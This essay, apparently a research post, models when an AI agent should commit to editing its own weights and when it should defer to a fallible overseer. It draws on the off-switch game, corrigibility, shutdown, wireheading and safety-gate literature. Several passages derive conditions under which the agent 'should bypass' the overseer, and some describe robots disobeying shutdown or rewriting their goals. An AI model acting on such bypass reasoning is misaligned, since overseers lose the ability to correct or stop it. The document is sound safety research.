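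The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a range for the ratio also gives a range for the posterior. Wald's procedure starts from chosen error rates, whereas the model here uses gains, losses and costs to determine which error rates are worth accepting. *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021) describes this reduction to a stopping problem when every observation has a fixed cost. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* uses the reduction to work out how long a scientist should keep gathering evidence that never becomes conclusive.

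The likeness to Wald's test is imperfect because the tests here can only find flaws. The posterior probability that the step is safe rises until a test finds a flaw, then drops to zero. An agent that starts above 0.48 therefore never falls gradually to 0.48, so the lower threshold matters only on the first day.

A mathematical proof, by contrast, can establish that a step is safe, and the agent becomes less confident the longer it searches without finding one. Many other tests give noisy scores that can mislead in either direction, and these are the closest to Wald's procedure. The table compares the three kinds of test, each at a cost of 0.05 a year. The proof search succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year if the step is safe. The strength of the noisy scores is set so that all three kinds would give a threshold of 0.984 if they were free.

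| What the tests can do | Give up below | Commit above |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.48 | 0.975 |
| Give noisy scores | 0.38 | 0.975 |
| Prove safety | 0.10 | 0.975 |

The upper threshold is almost the same in all three cases, but the lower one varies widely. With noisy scores, the agent can try a few tests and stop early if the results are poor. With a proof search, it can start out fairly hopeful and give up only after years of failure, almost nine if its initial belief is 0.9.

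With noisy scores and no testing costs, the required odds are D/G × k/(k − 1), where k depends on the discount rate and on how informative the scores are. The factor k/(k − 1) is the same markup as in McDonald and Siegel's investment rule, which sets a threshold for the ratio of benefits to costs rather than for odds.

Even under the best rule, an agent that starts out 90 percent confident a step is safe, and whose noisy tests each reduce its payoff, will clear 22 percent of flawed steps and abandon 5 percent of safe ones. It accepts the higher error rate on flawed steps because it considered a flaw unlikely. Current agents are often poorly calibrated, and if the initial 90 percent is unfounded, the rule offers much less protection than its threshold of 0.975 suggests.

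### When no amount of confidence is enough

So far, an agent that never commits ends up with nothing. But an agent that leaves its weights alone usually keeps doing useful work. Let b be the value of that work per year, so that carrying on forever is worth B = b/ρ. If committing ends the old arrangement whether or not the step is safe, a safe step gains only G − B, and a flawed one loses D + B. The required odds become

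(1 + μ/ρ) × (D + B)/(G − B).

| Yearly value of the status quo | Static threshold | Best threshold | Years of testing from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.984 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.992 | 5.3 |
| 0.09 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 8.6 |
| 0.10 or more | None | None | Never commits |

At 0.10 a year, the status quo is worth as much as a safe step. The agent should then never commit, whatever p is, because it would gain nothing even if it were certain the step was safe. Gang and Shin's worker is in the same position when the wage is high enough.

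A bad status quo has the opposite effect. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the life-years of people now alive. It assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, about 1,400 if the launch goes well, and none if it goes badly. If the only alternative is never launching, launching now raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of it going badly is below about 97 percent. In the notation here, D is 40 years and G is 1,360, so the static threshold is about a 3 percent chance of safety.

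Adding tests that find flaws at a rate of 0.5 a year raises that threshold to 38 percent. Mortality serves as the discount rate in this calculation, since people who die while waiting miss the benefit. The rule depends heavily on what G and D include. For example, also counting future generations as part of the loss would give a far higher threshold.

An agent may also have reason never to commit if its tests miss some flaws. Suppose the tests can't detect one flaw in five. An agent that starts 90 percent sure the step is safe could then test forever and still be only 97.8 percent sure. It should commit at 96.6 percent, which is below the original threshold, because by then the tests have ruled out most of the flaws they can detect. But if the possible loss were 50 instead of 10, no amount of testing would make the step worth taking, so the agent should give up immediately, even though the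 tests are free.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that rely on stored information, such as a shipping address saved two months ago. Before an irreversible action, the agent can go ahead, check the information or decline. As the harm from being wrong increases, the best choice can move from going ahead to checking, and then to declining without a check. By then the harm is so great that even a reassuring result from an imperfect check would not justify going ahead.

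Suppose, for example, that the address has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a check is 90 percent reliable, and checking is a tenth as bad as declining. The agent should go ahead if a mistake would be less than about 3 times as bad as declining, and check if it would be between 3 and 72 times as bad. Above that, it should decline without checking, so more dangerous actions don't always call for more checking.

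### Retirement and testing, item by item

At the threshold in the testing model, two yearly amounts balance, like the wage and leisure in Ashraf and Salisbury's model. At a posterior of 0.984, another year of testing would avoid about 0.082 of expected loss, but the delay would lose the same amount.

| Retirement | Testing a step | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | The posterior | Wealth pays for retirement, but confidence pays for nothing |
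| The wage | Expected loss avoided by testing, μ(1 − p)D a year | The wage is steady, but the benefit of testing shrinks as confidence grows |
| Leisure | Getting the gain sooner, worth ρ[pG − (1 − p)D] a year | Leisure lasts as long as the retiree does, but a flawed step brings no benefit at all |
| Mortality | The discount rate, plus any chance of losing the opportunity | Death ends retirement as well as work, but a lost opportunity only ends the waiting |
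| Planning never to retire | Giving up on the step | The worker keeps earning, but the agent may have no comparable income |

Higher mortality lowers the threshold in Ashraf and Salisbury's model, and a higher discount rate lowers it in the testing model. Doubling the discount rate to 20 percent, for example, brings the threshold down from 0.984 to 0.972. The reasons differ, though. An older worker has fewer years to pay for, while an impatient agent settles for less certainty because delay costs it more. (A rival who might act first adds a further complication, because its release can do harm of its own.)

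The last row of the table matches more closely than might be expected. At a posterior of 0.48, with tests that only find flaws, the agent is indifferent between giving up at once and testing for up to seven and a half years. These plans are very different, like the two that tie on Ashraf and Salisbury's indifference curve, and the value function has a kink in both cases. With noisy scores the kink disappears, and at a posterior of 0.38 the agent is indifferent only between giving up now and giving up a moment later. Random wealth smooths away the kink in the retirement problem in much the same way.

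### Why an agent can't save up confidence

The weakest row in the table pairs wealth with the posterior. In Ashraf and Salisbury's model, a worker who spends less than she earns will reach her retirement threshold if she lives long enough. The agent can't plan to reach its threshold in a similar way, because a posterior is a martingale, meaning its expected future value always equals its present value.

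If an agent is 0.9 confident that a step is safe and follows the best rule with free tests, it has a 91.5 percent chance of reaching 0.984 and an 8.5 percent chance of finding a flaw and dropping to zero. The agent will probably become more confident, but its average confidence across the two outcomes is still 0.9. If it expected a higher average, it should already be more confident now.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati treat this as the one restriction that every experiment must satisfy. It means that an agent starting at p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher posterior threshold q, whatever tests it runs and however many. From 0.5, the chance of reaching 0.984 is at most 51 percent.

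*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves the martingale property for a language model that must decide, partway through an answer, whether to hand the question to a stronger model. Shaikh warns that this property does not make waiting pointless. An option on a share can have value even when the share price is a martingale, because the holder can respond to how the price moves.

Wang and colleagues show how a designer could undervalue checks by scoring each one on how much it lowers the expected loss from an action the agent has already chosen. On average a check doesn't lower that loss, so an agent using this score would have no reason to run one. The score leaves out the chance that a result would change the decision.

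The martingale property explains only part of the difference from retirement. The agent's doubt is also a probability, so it can't rise above 1. In Farhi and Panageas's model, the worker retires once Z, the value to her of one more dollar, has fallen far enough. When her discount rate equals the interest rate, as in the worked example, Z is a martingale too, yet she is certain to retire eventually. Z can fall on almost every path as long as it rises enormously on a few very rare ones. The agent's doubt can't rise that far, so it can shrink in most cases only if it grows to near certainty in a fixed share of the others.

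### What an agent can build up

The martingale property applies to evidence about a step that stays the same, but an agent or its developer can also change the step. Bostrom separates safety work that makes a system less dangerous from work that only reveals how dangerous it is. The first kind can raise the probability of safety on average because it changes the system being judged.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models this kind of work as a stock of safety knowledge that a laboratory builds up and applies to later models. The main scenario limits the monthly risk of catastrophe, which sets a minimum stock. To reach it, the laboratory has to halve the risk almost six times, which would take about 17 months if it put all its computing power into safety research. These figures come from a forecasting group's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety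 research is, so the laboratory is like a worker who knows how much she needs to save but not what her savings will earn.

An agent can also build up its ability to test, for instance by writing better test cases or learning to read its own weights. That doesn't make the step safer or raise the posterior on average. It raises μ, the rate at which the agent finds flaws. With the other numbers as in the original example and free tests, the effects are:

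| Rate of finding flaws, per year | Threshold | Years of testing from 0.9 | Years of testing from 0.95 | Value of the option at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.972 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.984 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.991 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.73 |

Better tests raise the threshold but shorten the wait for an agent starting at 0.9, just as better investments lead a worker to set a higher target and reach it sooner. For an agent starting at 0.95, the wait is longest when tests are moderately good, because weak tests aren't worth waiting for and strong ones finish quickly. Bostrom finds the same pattern for safety work in general, where both very slow and very fast progress favor an early launch.

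The ability to test is therefore the closest thing the agent has to savings. At a posterior of 0.9, doubling the rate at which tests find flaws from 0.5 to 1 raises the value of the option from 0.51 to 0.64. That improvement would justify spending up to about two years building better tests, even if the agent could test nothing in the meantime. The rate can also change the decision at a given level of confidence. At a posterior of 0.985, the agent should commit if the rate is 0.5 but keep testing if it is 1.

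## When should an agent wait for an overseer who may be wrong?

An agent that is unsure whether a step is safe can run its own tests, and it can also describe the step to an overseer and let her decide. Her decision works like one more test if she judges well, but if she judges badly she may block a safe step or approve a flawed one.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the simplest model of this choice. A robot is considering a step worth U to a human. She knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, and it has three options. It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the step and wait for her to either let it go ahead or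 switch it off.

Without her help, the robot has to go by the average value of the step, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). A human who always chooses correctly allows the step exactly when U is positive, which makes waiting worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of waiting is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is Fisher's formula for quasi-option value in the case where preserved land is worth nothing. But Fisher's planner makes the later decision herself, whereas the robot relies on a person's judgement.

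The advantage of waiting is positive whenever the agent thinks the step could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it equals the expected gain from good outcomes or the expected harm from bad ones, whichever is smaller. The step in the testing model gains 1 if it is safe and loses 10 if flawed. If it is safe with probability 0.9, the expected gain is 0.9 and the expected harm is 1, so waiting for a perfect overseer adds 0.9. At 0.99, the expected harm is only 0.1, so waiting adds 0.1, because the agent would have gone ahead anyway and the overseer helps only in the one case in a hundred when the step is flawed.

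The case for waiting depends on a link between the overseer's answer and U. If only lightning could switch the robot off, waiting would give it a mixture of acting and being off. That can't be better than the better of the two, so the robot would have no reason to keep the switch.

### How reliable does the overseer need to be?

Suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not the step is safe. With p for the probability that it is safe, G for the gain and D for the loss, waiting is worth

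p(1 − ε)G − (1 − p)εD.

At p = 0.9, acting alone loses 0.1 on average, so the agent should do nothing unless waiting is better, which it is if ε is below about 0.47. At p = 0.99, acting alone is worth 0.89, and waiting is better only if ε is below about 0.09. So an agent that is 90 percent confident should consult an overseer who is right slightly more than half the time, while one that is 99 percent confident should consult her only if she is right more than nine times in ten.

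In general, the highest error rate the agent should accept is the smaller of pG and (1 − p)D, divided by their sum. This formula and the other figures for this step are new calculations.

| Probability that the step is safe | Best choice without an overseer | What a perfect overseer adds | Wait only if she errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Do nothing | 0.50 | 9% |
| 0.7 | Do nothing | 0.70 | 19% |
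| 0.9 | Do nothing | 0.90 | 47% |
| 0.95 | Act | 0.50 | 34% |
| 0.99 | Act | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.999 | Act | 0.01 | 1% |

The agent should be most tolerant of an unreliable overseer when its confidence is at the static threshold of 0.909, where acting and doing nothing are equally good and any information helps. As its confidence rises above that, the overseer has to be increasingly reliable to be worth waiting for.

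The rule also gives two thresholds for the posterior. If the overseer errs 10 percent of the time, the agent should do nothing below 0.53, ask between 0.53 and 0.989, and act alone above 0.989. In odds form, the upper threshold is the static threshold multiplied by (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the overseer's error rate. In the testing model, the option to keep testing multiplied the odds by six, the same increase that comes from being able to ask an overseer who is wrong one time in seven.

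The overseer may also take time to answer. If the agent discounts the future at 10 percent a year and is 99 percent confident, it should be willing to wait almost 13 months for a perfect overseer, but only six months for one who errs 5 percent of the time.

The two kinds of error matter very differently. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot any beliefs about U and let the human's error rate differ between good and bad steps. They find that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the step is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. (Their main theorem contains a slip in the formula for waiting, but its proof has the right version.)

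If false approvals and false vetoes have separate rates, whether a 99 percent confident agent should wait depends mostly on the rate of false vetoes. It should wait for a lax overseer who approves half of all flawed steps but never blocks a safe one, because waiting is then worth 0.94. It should bypass a strict overseer who catches every flaw but blocks 11 percent of safe steps, because waiting is then worth only 0.88. *Human Control* (2023) has the same issue. It proves that a value-learning agent shuts down when it should, but one of its assumptions is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

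Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the human allows the step with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier judgement. With β = 1, she would approve the flawed step about once in 22,000 times, but she would block the safe one 27 percent of the time, because a gain of 1 is small compared with the noise in her judgement. The agent should therefore bypass her once its confidence that the step is safe passes 0.974, even though she would almost never approve a flawed one.

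They also derive the advantage of waiting when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It is

σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where S is how sharply her approval responds to U on average, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what overruling would cost if it were random. With a perfect overseer and σ = 1, the advantage is 0.40 when the mean is 0, 0.08 when it is 1, and less than 0.01 when it is 2.

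An agent is sometimes clearly right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler wouldn't understand a fault well enough to respond to it.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far the overseer has known everything relevant, but an agent that has just tested its own weights may know things she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in that case the agent should sometimes act without deferring to her, even if she is perfectly rational and they want exactly the same thing.

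In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four cases are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
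| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. She does best to approve only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, she can keep the same policy, but the average payoff rises to 1.75 because the older code now also runs on the older system.

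Giving the overseer more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask before running code. If she can see the whole number, it should ask about one type of code and run the other immediately. Knowing the full number lets her avoid the worst combination of code and version, but only if she can infer from being asked which type of code the assistant has. She couldn't infer this if the assistant asked about both types.

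Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the human an extra message, can also make it ask less. In these examples, asking less is good for the human because the assistant shares her goals. The results are more worrying for designers, who might expect a better-informed overseer to receive more questions. Only the extreme cases are simple. The assistant can always defer if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to if it knows everything she knows.

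*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or check. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. For example, a warehouse robot about to pull an item off a high shelf senses that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator can't see. Only the operator knows how much she minds dropped loads.

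For an operator who minds, retrieving the item is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30 percent, so she expects to gain 49 and would approve. She would step in only if she put the chance above 34 percent. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to say yes, so it retrieves the item without asking, and the shelf comes down.

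But the robot would have asked only because it knew the shelf was bad. If the operator understood that, she would stop the robot. Given that understanding, the robot should ask whenever it sees a bad shelf and thinks there is more than a 12 percent chance that she minds. In the example the robot puts that chance at 50 percent, and the new arrangement is worth an extra 96 on average. The operator's error rate therefore depends on how she interprets the question. She approves every bad shelf if she treats it as routine and none if she treats it as a warning.

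Tong shows that the problem can resolve itself over repeated rounds, as the operator sees loads fall or learns what the robot's questions mean. This helps little when the step is irreversible, because there may be no next round.

An agent can wait for an overseer without trusting her about everything. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study the reverse case, in which a human decides whether to delegate to an AI. She needs near-perfect alignment and complete trust in the AI's beliefs to delegate every possible decision, but much less to delegate a narrow class of them. In one example, it always rains when a forecaster says 60 percent and never when he says 40. He is badly calibrated, but she should still let him decide whether to bet on rain, whatever the odds. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that consults a human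 about one kind of step.

### When the agent's confidence is the problem

The reliability threshold uses the agent's own estimate of how safe the step is. Suppose the agent is 99 percent confident that a step is safe, but such steps are safe only 90 percent of the time, and the overseer errs 20 percent of the time. The agent estimates that acting alone is worth 0.89 and waiting is worth 0.77, so it acts. In fact, acting loses 0.10 on average, while waiting would gain 0.52.

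*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more extreme case. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten values the −50 outcome at +54 because a programmer got a sign wrong.

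The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. It can use her instruction to shut down only to judge whether the action is worth 2 or 54, and it considers both better than shutting down. The mistake leads to disaster in 5 percent of games and causes an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can win in any game. If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, she can average 0.9 by telling it to take the safe action and shutting it down if it doesn't. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which she can give that instruction, the problem comes back.

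Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not defer because it does not value learning or is not certain that it would learn what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the agent's sources of information as well as on its calibration.

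Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Adding uncertainty is the obvious way to make it more willing to wait, but this also makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. A single best guess, such as a standard neural network gives, isn't enough. The paper also shows that forcing her to choose between options she can't compare makes her look less rational than she is, because she may answer one way today and the other way tomorrow, and the robot will treat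 the inconsistency as error. This alone may make an agent stop deferring to an overseer who has to say yes or no to everything.

### Deference that does not depend on the estimate

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the off-switch game, corrigibility is a by-product of the agent's uncertainty, so it can disappear if the agent becomes certain. The main alternative is to build corrigibility in directly.

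In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate values in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding effects that are hard to reverse, and doing its task. The values are weighted far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait.

For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and any irreversible effect gets the full penalty of −1. The weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting is then worth 86 points, while not waiting could gain the agent at most 85 from truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined. This comparison doesn't depend on p or ε, so the agent waits however confident it is and however unreliable the overseer is. It also waits regardless of what each side knows, which removes the odd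 effects that Garber and colleagues found.

An agent that always waits will sometimes wait when it should act. If the agent's 99 percent confidence is justified and the overseer errs 20 percent of the time, always waiting does 0.12 worse than acting alone. If the agent is actually right only 90 percent of the time, always waiting does 0.62 better. A designer who had to choose between the two policies should therefore make the agent always wait if she thinks there is more than about a 16 percent chance that the agent is right only 90 percent of the time when it reports 99 percent confidence. Current agents are often so poorly calibrated that this threshold is easy to meet.

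With a bad enough overseer, always waiting can be worse than doing nothing. At p = 0.9, this happens once ε passes 0.47. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. The five values guarantee a benefit only if the human is vigilant, meaning she switches the agent off whenever she expects that to be better.

Benavoli and colleagues also rank the values, but they give obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task instead of a finite weight. They show that if the agent adds the two values together, a valuable enough task can outweigh the instruction. Nayebi can use finite weights because the value of the task has a known limit.

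Neither approach fully solves Carey's problem, because an agent can learn the wrong version of the value that tells it to wait. Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure assumes that the learned values are close to the intended ones in every possible situation. This assumption is demanding, but an agent has much less to get right in learning "wait when you can" than in learning everything people care about. Carey makes a similar case for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works.

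### Exact indifference and preference gaps

Another approach is utility indifference, which gives the agent the same utility from being shut down as it expected from continuing. Carey shows that this approach is fragile. If avoiding the off switch would slightly reduce the faulty robot's utility, the robot leaves the switch alone and the human can stop it. If avoiding the switch would slightly increase its utility, perhaps because the robot can use the parts for something else, it avoids the switch and the disaster follows. Similarly, one extra dollar would decide whether a worker on the retirement indifference curve retires.

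In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes a sturdier alternative called a preferential gap. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither after a small improvement to one of them. For example, someone torn between becoming a teacher or a nurse is usually still torn if the nurse's salary rises by a dollar. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would have made her prefer nursing.

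Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events in which it is shut down at the same time. It would rather do its work well than badly, whether shutdown comes at noon or midnight, but it has no preference between the two times. Under some further conditions, it ignores how likely each shutdown time is when it chooses what to do.

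Suppose such an agent could spend 0.01 on jamming its off switch. Jamming it would leave the agent with 0.01 less whenever the shutdown comes, so it leaves the switch alone. It doesn't need to estimate the overseer's reliability or believe that she knows best.

The rule itself limits this protection. If the agent earned 0.01 for taking the switch apart, however soon shutdown came, it would do better at every possible shutdown time by taking the switch apart, so it would do so. Unlike exact indifference, the gap protects the switch against a bonus the agent gets only by running longer, but not against one it gets whenever shutdown comes.

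A common objection to preferential gaps is that they could lead an agent to make trades that leave it worse off. The agent might swap a slightly better version of option A for option B, since it prefers neither, and then swap B for the ordinary version of A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that such agents need not lose out in this way. One safeguard would be for the agent to remember what it has turned down and never accept anything worse.

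In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the proposal is needed and thinks its drawbacks are too great. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen without one. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so receiving one may change the agent's preference. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something foul but drops it when told to.

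The part of this reply that treats an instruction as evidence repeats the argument of the off-switch game and depends on the same conditions. Carey's faulty robot also updates on the instruction it receives, but disobeys anyway. Thorstad answers that nobody has shown that future agents are likely to be so wrong that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the argument that shutdown will be hard, but it gives a designer little reason to omit a safeguard.

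The objection about lost reward is harder to dismiss. In simple grid worlds, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins efficiently whatever the game's length, while choosing almost evenly between long and short games. Thorstad points out that such an agent loses a lot when the longer game is much better. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100.

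It can also be inferred from the definition that preferential gaps over shutdown times don't make an agent wait for approval. An overseer who blocks a change to the agent's weights but leaves it running hasn't changed when the agent will shut down. The agent therefore has ordinary preferences between getting its way and being overruled, and it may prefer to bypass her. To make it respect a veto on a single step, a designer would need something like the top value on Nayebi's list.

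## Does the retirement model fit self-modification?

A worker who retires gives up her wage but keeps her judgement, so she will know if retirement disappoints her. She will also rarely face the decision more than once or twice. An agent that edits its own weights may lose the ability to recognise a bad edit, and it may have to decide on another edit the next day.

### Who judges the result?

The worker needs a single scale to compare retiring with continuing to work. She has one because she knows beforehand how leisure will change the value of her spending. If she could choose how much more a dollar is worth to her in retirement, and judged retirement by the number she chose, she would pick an enormous number and retire with almost no savings.

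An agent that can edit its own goals may be in that position. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1.

Whether the agent submits the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose a win scores 1, the agent wins half its games, and each game counts for 10 percent less than the one before (these numbers are not from the paper). After the edit, the agent would stop trying and never win again.

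| Kind of agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its edited self | 5 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than give itself the top score forever. An ignorant agent sees no difference between editing itself and leaving itself unchanged, so it may wreck itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only harmless edits, because every later version serves the original goal as well as the original agent would have.

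*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent judging by its present utility function will not change it, but only for agents that need a strict gain before making any edit. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful, follows the same principle. According to *Goedel Machines*, it can adopt a new utility function only if the new one is provably better as judged by the old one.

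A realistic agent can therefore face a proper stopping problem, in which it judges the harm from a flawed edit by its present values. But it will also resist designers who try to correct a mistaken goal. If its goal is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected reward.

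The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do, but an agent testing a step for hidden flaws doesn't know that. So a designer can use the result to decide which values to use when measuring the harm, but not to estimate how likely the harm is.

### A mistake that nobody notices

A disappointed retiree can go back to work, as some in Maestas's study did, because she notices that something is wrong. In the testing model, being able to restore the old weights lowered the threshold from 0.984 to 0.923, but it would rise to 0.973 if the agent and its overseer noticed only half of all flaws.

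*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls an agent teachable if it can still take in corrections after any series of edits it is allowed to make. The paper illustrates the risk with a small classifier trained on artificial data. One copy stopped training at a fixed limit, and another continued to 2.4 times that limit. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. The same small amount of corrective training then raised accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first copy and 0.44 in the second.

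The difference is in the direction that fits the argument, but it is much smaller than the reported spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points, and neither copy edited itself. The method seems more useful than the result. Before keeping an edit, an overseer could give the edited agent a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes. The paper proposes rejecting any edit that lowers this response below a set level, even if the edit makes the agent better at its work.

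### One retirement, many edits

If each accepted change independently has a 1 percent chance of being bad, 100 changes have a 63 percent chance of including at least one bad one. At the testing model's threshold of 0.984, that chance is 81 percent.

This doesn't by itself show that the single-step threshold is wrong. If each safe change gains 1 and each flawed one loses 10, accepting 100 changes at that threshold would produce gains of about 98 and losses of about 16. If the agent can absorb each loss separately, it should accept all 100.

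The threshold fails when one bad change spoils the later ones. Suppose a flaw disables the agent's tests, and the agent then accepts any proposal that looks 90 percent safe before testing. A change accepted after proper testing gains 0.82 on average, while one accepted without testing loses 0.1, so the flaw turns every later change from an expected gain into an expected loss. Changes to what the agent values or whether it can learn are dangerous for the same reason. The retirement models don't include this risk, because the worker makes no later commitment that a bad retirement could spoil.

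When flaws can spread like this, it makes sense to limit the chance of ever accepting one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a procedure for this in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. The agent may use quick tests to pick a promising change, but it must then freeze the change and compare it with the current version on fresh data. Attempt k has an error allowance, the highest permitted chance of accepting a change that is no real improvement, and the allowances must add up to no more than a fixed total δ.

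One suitable schedule gives the kth attempt an allowance of δ/[k(k + 1)]. If δ is 5 percent, the first attempt gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.05 percent, and the infinite series adds to 5 percent. The agent sets each allowance before seeing the results, and failed attempts use theirs up too. Since the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, the agent has at most a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. The attempts needn't be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that came before it.

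Wu and colleagues simulated a program that calculates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides them up. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds of proposed changes. When the program relied on a quick screening test of eight comparisons at one accuracy setting, 76.5 percent of runs included at least one accepted change that was no improvement. Some of those changes made no difference, so they did no harm. The researchers also tried the procedure on an image classifier, which accepted one change and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure runs, but two attempts are too few to tell how often it errs.

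The evidence needed grows slowly as the test becomes stricter. By the formula Wu and colleagues give for one simple test, about 9,500 comparisons are enough for a 90 percent chance of confirming a five-point improvement on the first attempt, and 20,100 are enough on the hundredth. The evidence needed roughly doubles while the allowance shrinks by a factor of about 5,000. Small improvements are more of a problem, because an improvement half as large needs four times as much evidence.

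### Finite risk and unlimited good changes

An allowance that keeps shrinking might eventually stop the agent from accepting anything. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a safety gate, meaning a check that accepts or rejects each proposed change, can avoid this. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts proposal n if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts proposal n if it is safe. Scrivens requires a finite total risk and an unlimited total of good changes:

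Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The two requirements can conflict if the gate relies on a score on which safe and unsafe proposals overlap. A stricter gate then turns away more safe proposals too, because

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much the scores overlap, and β is below 1. Suppose δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Then the total of TPRₙ is finite as well, provided that scores which almost prove a proposal safe are rare enough. The gate will in effect close.

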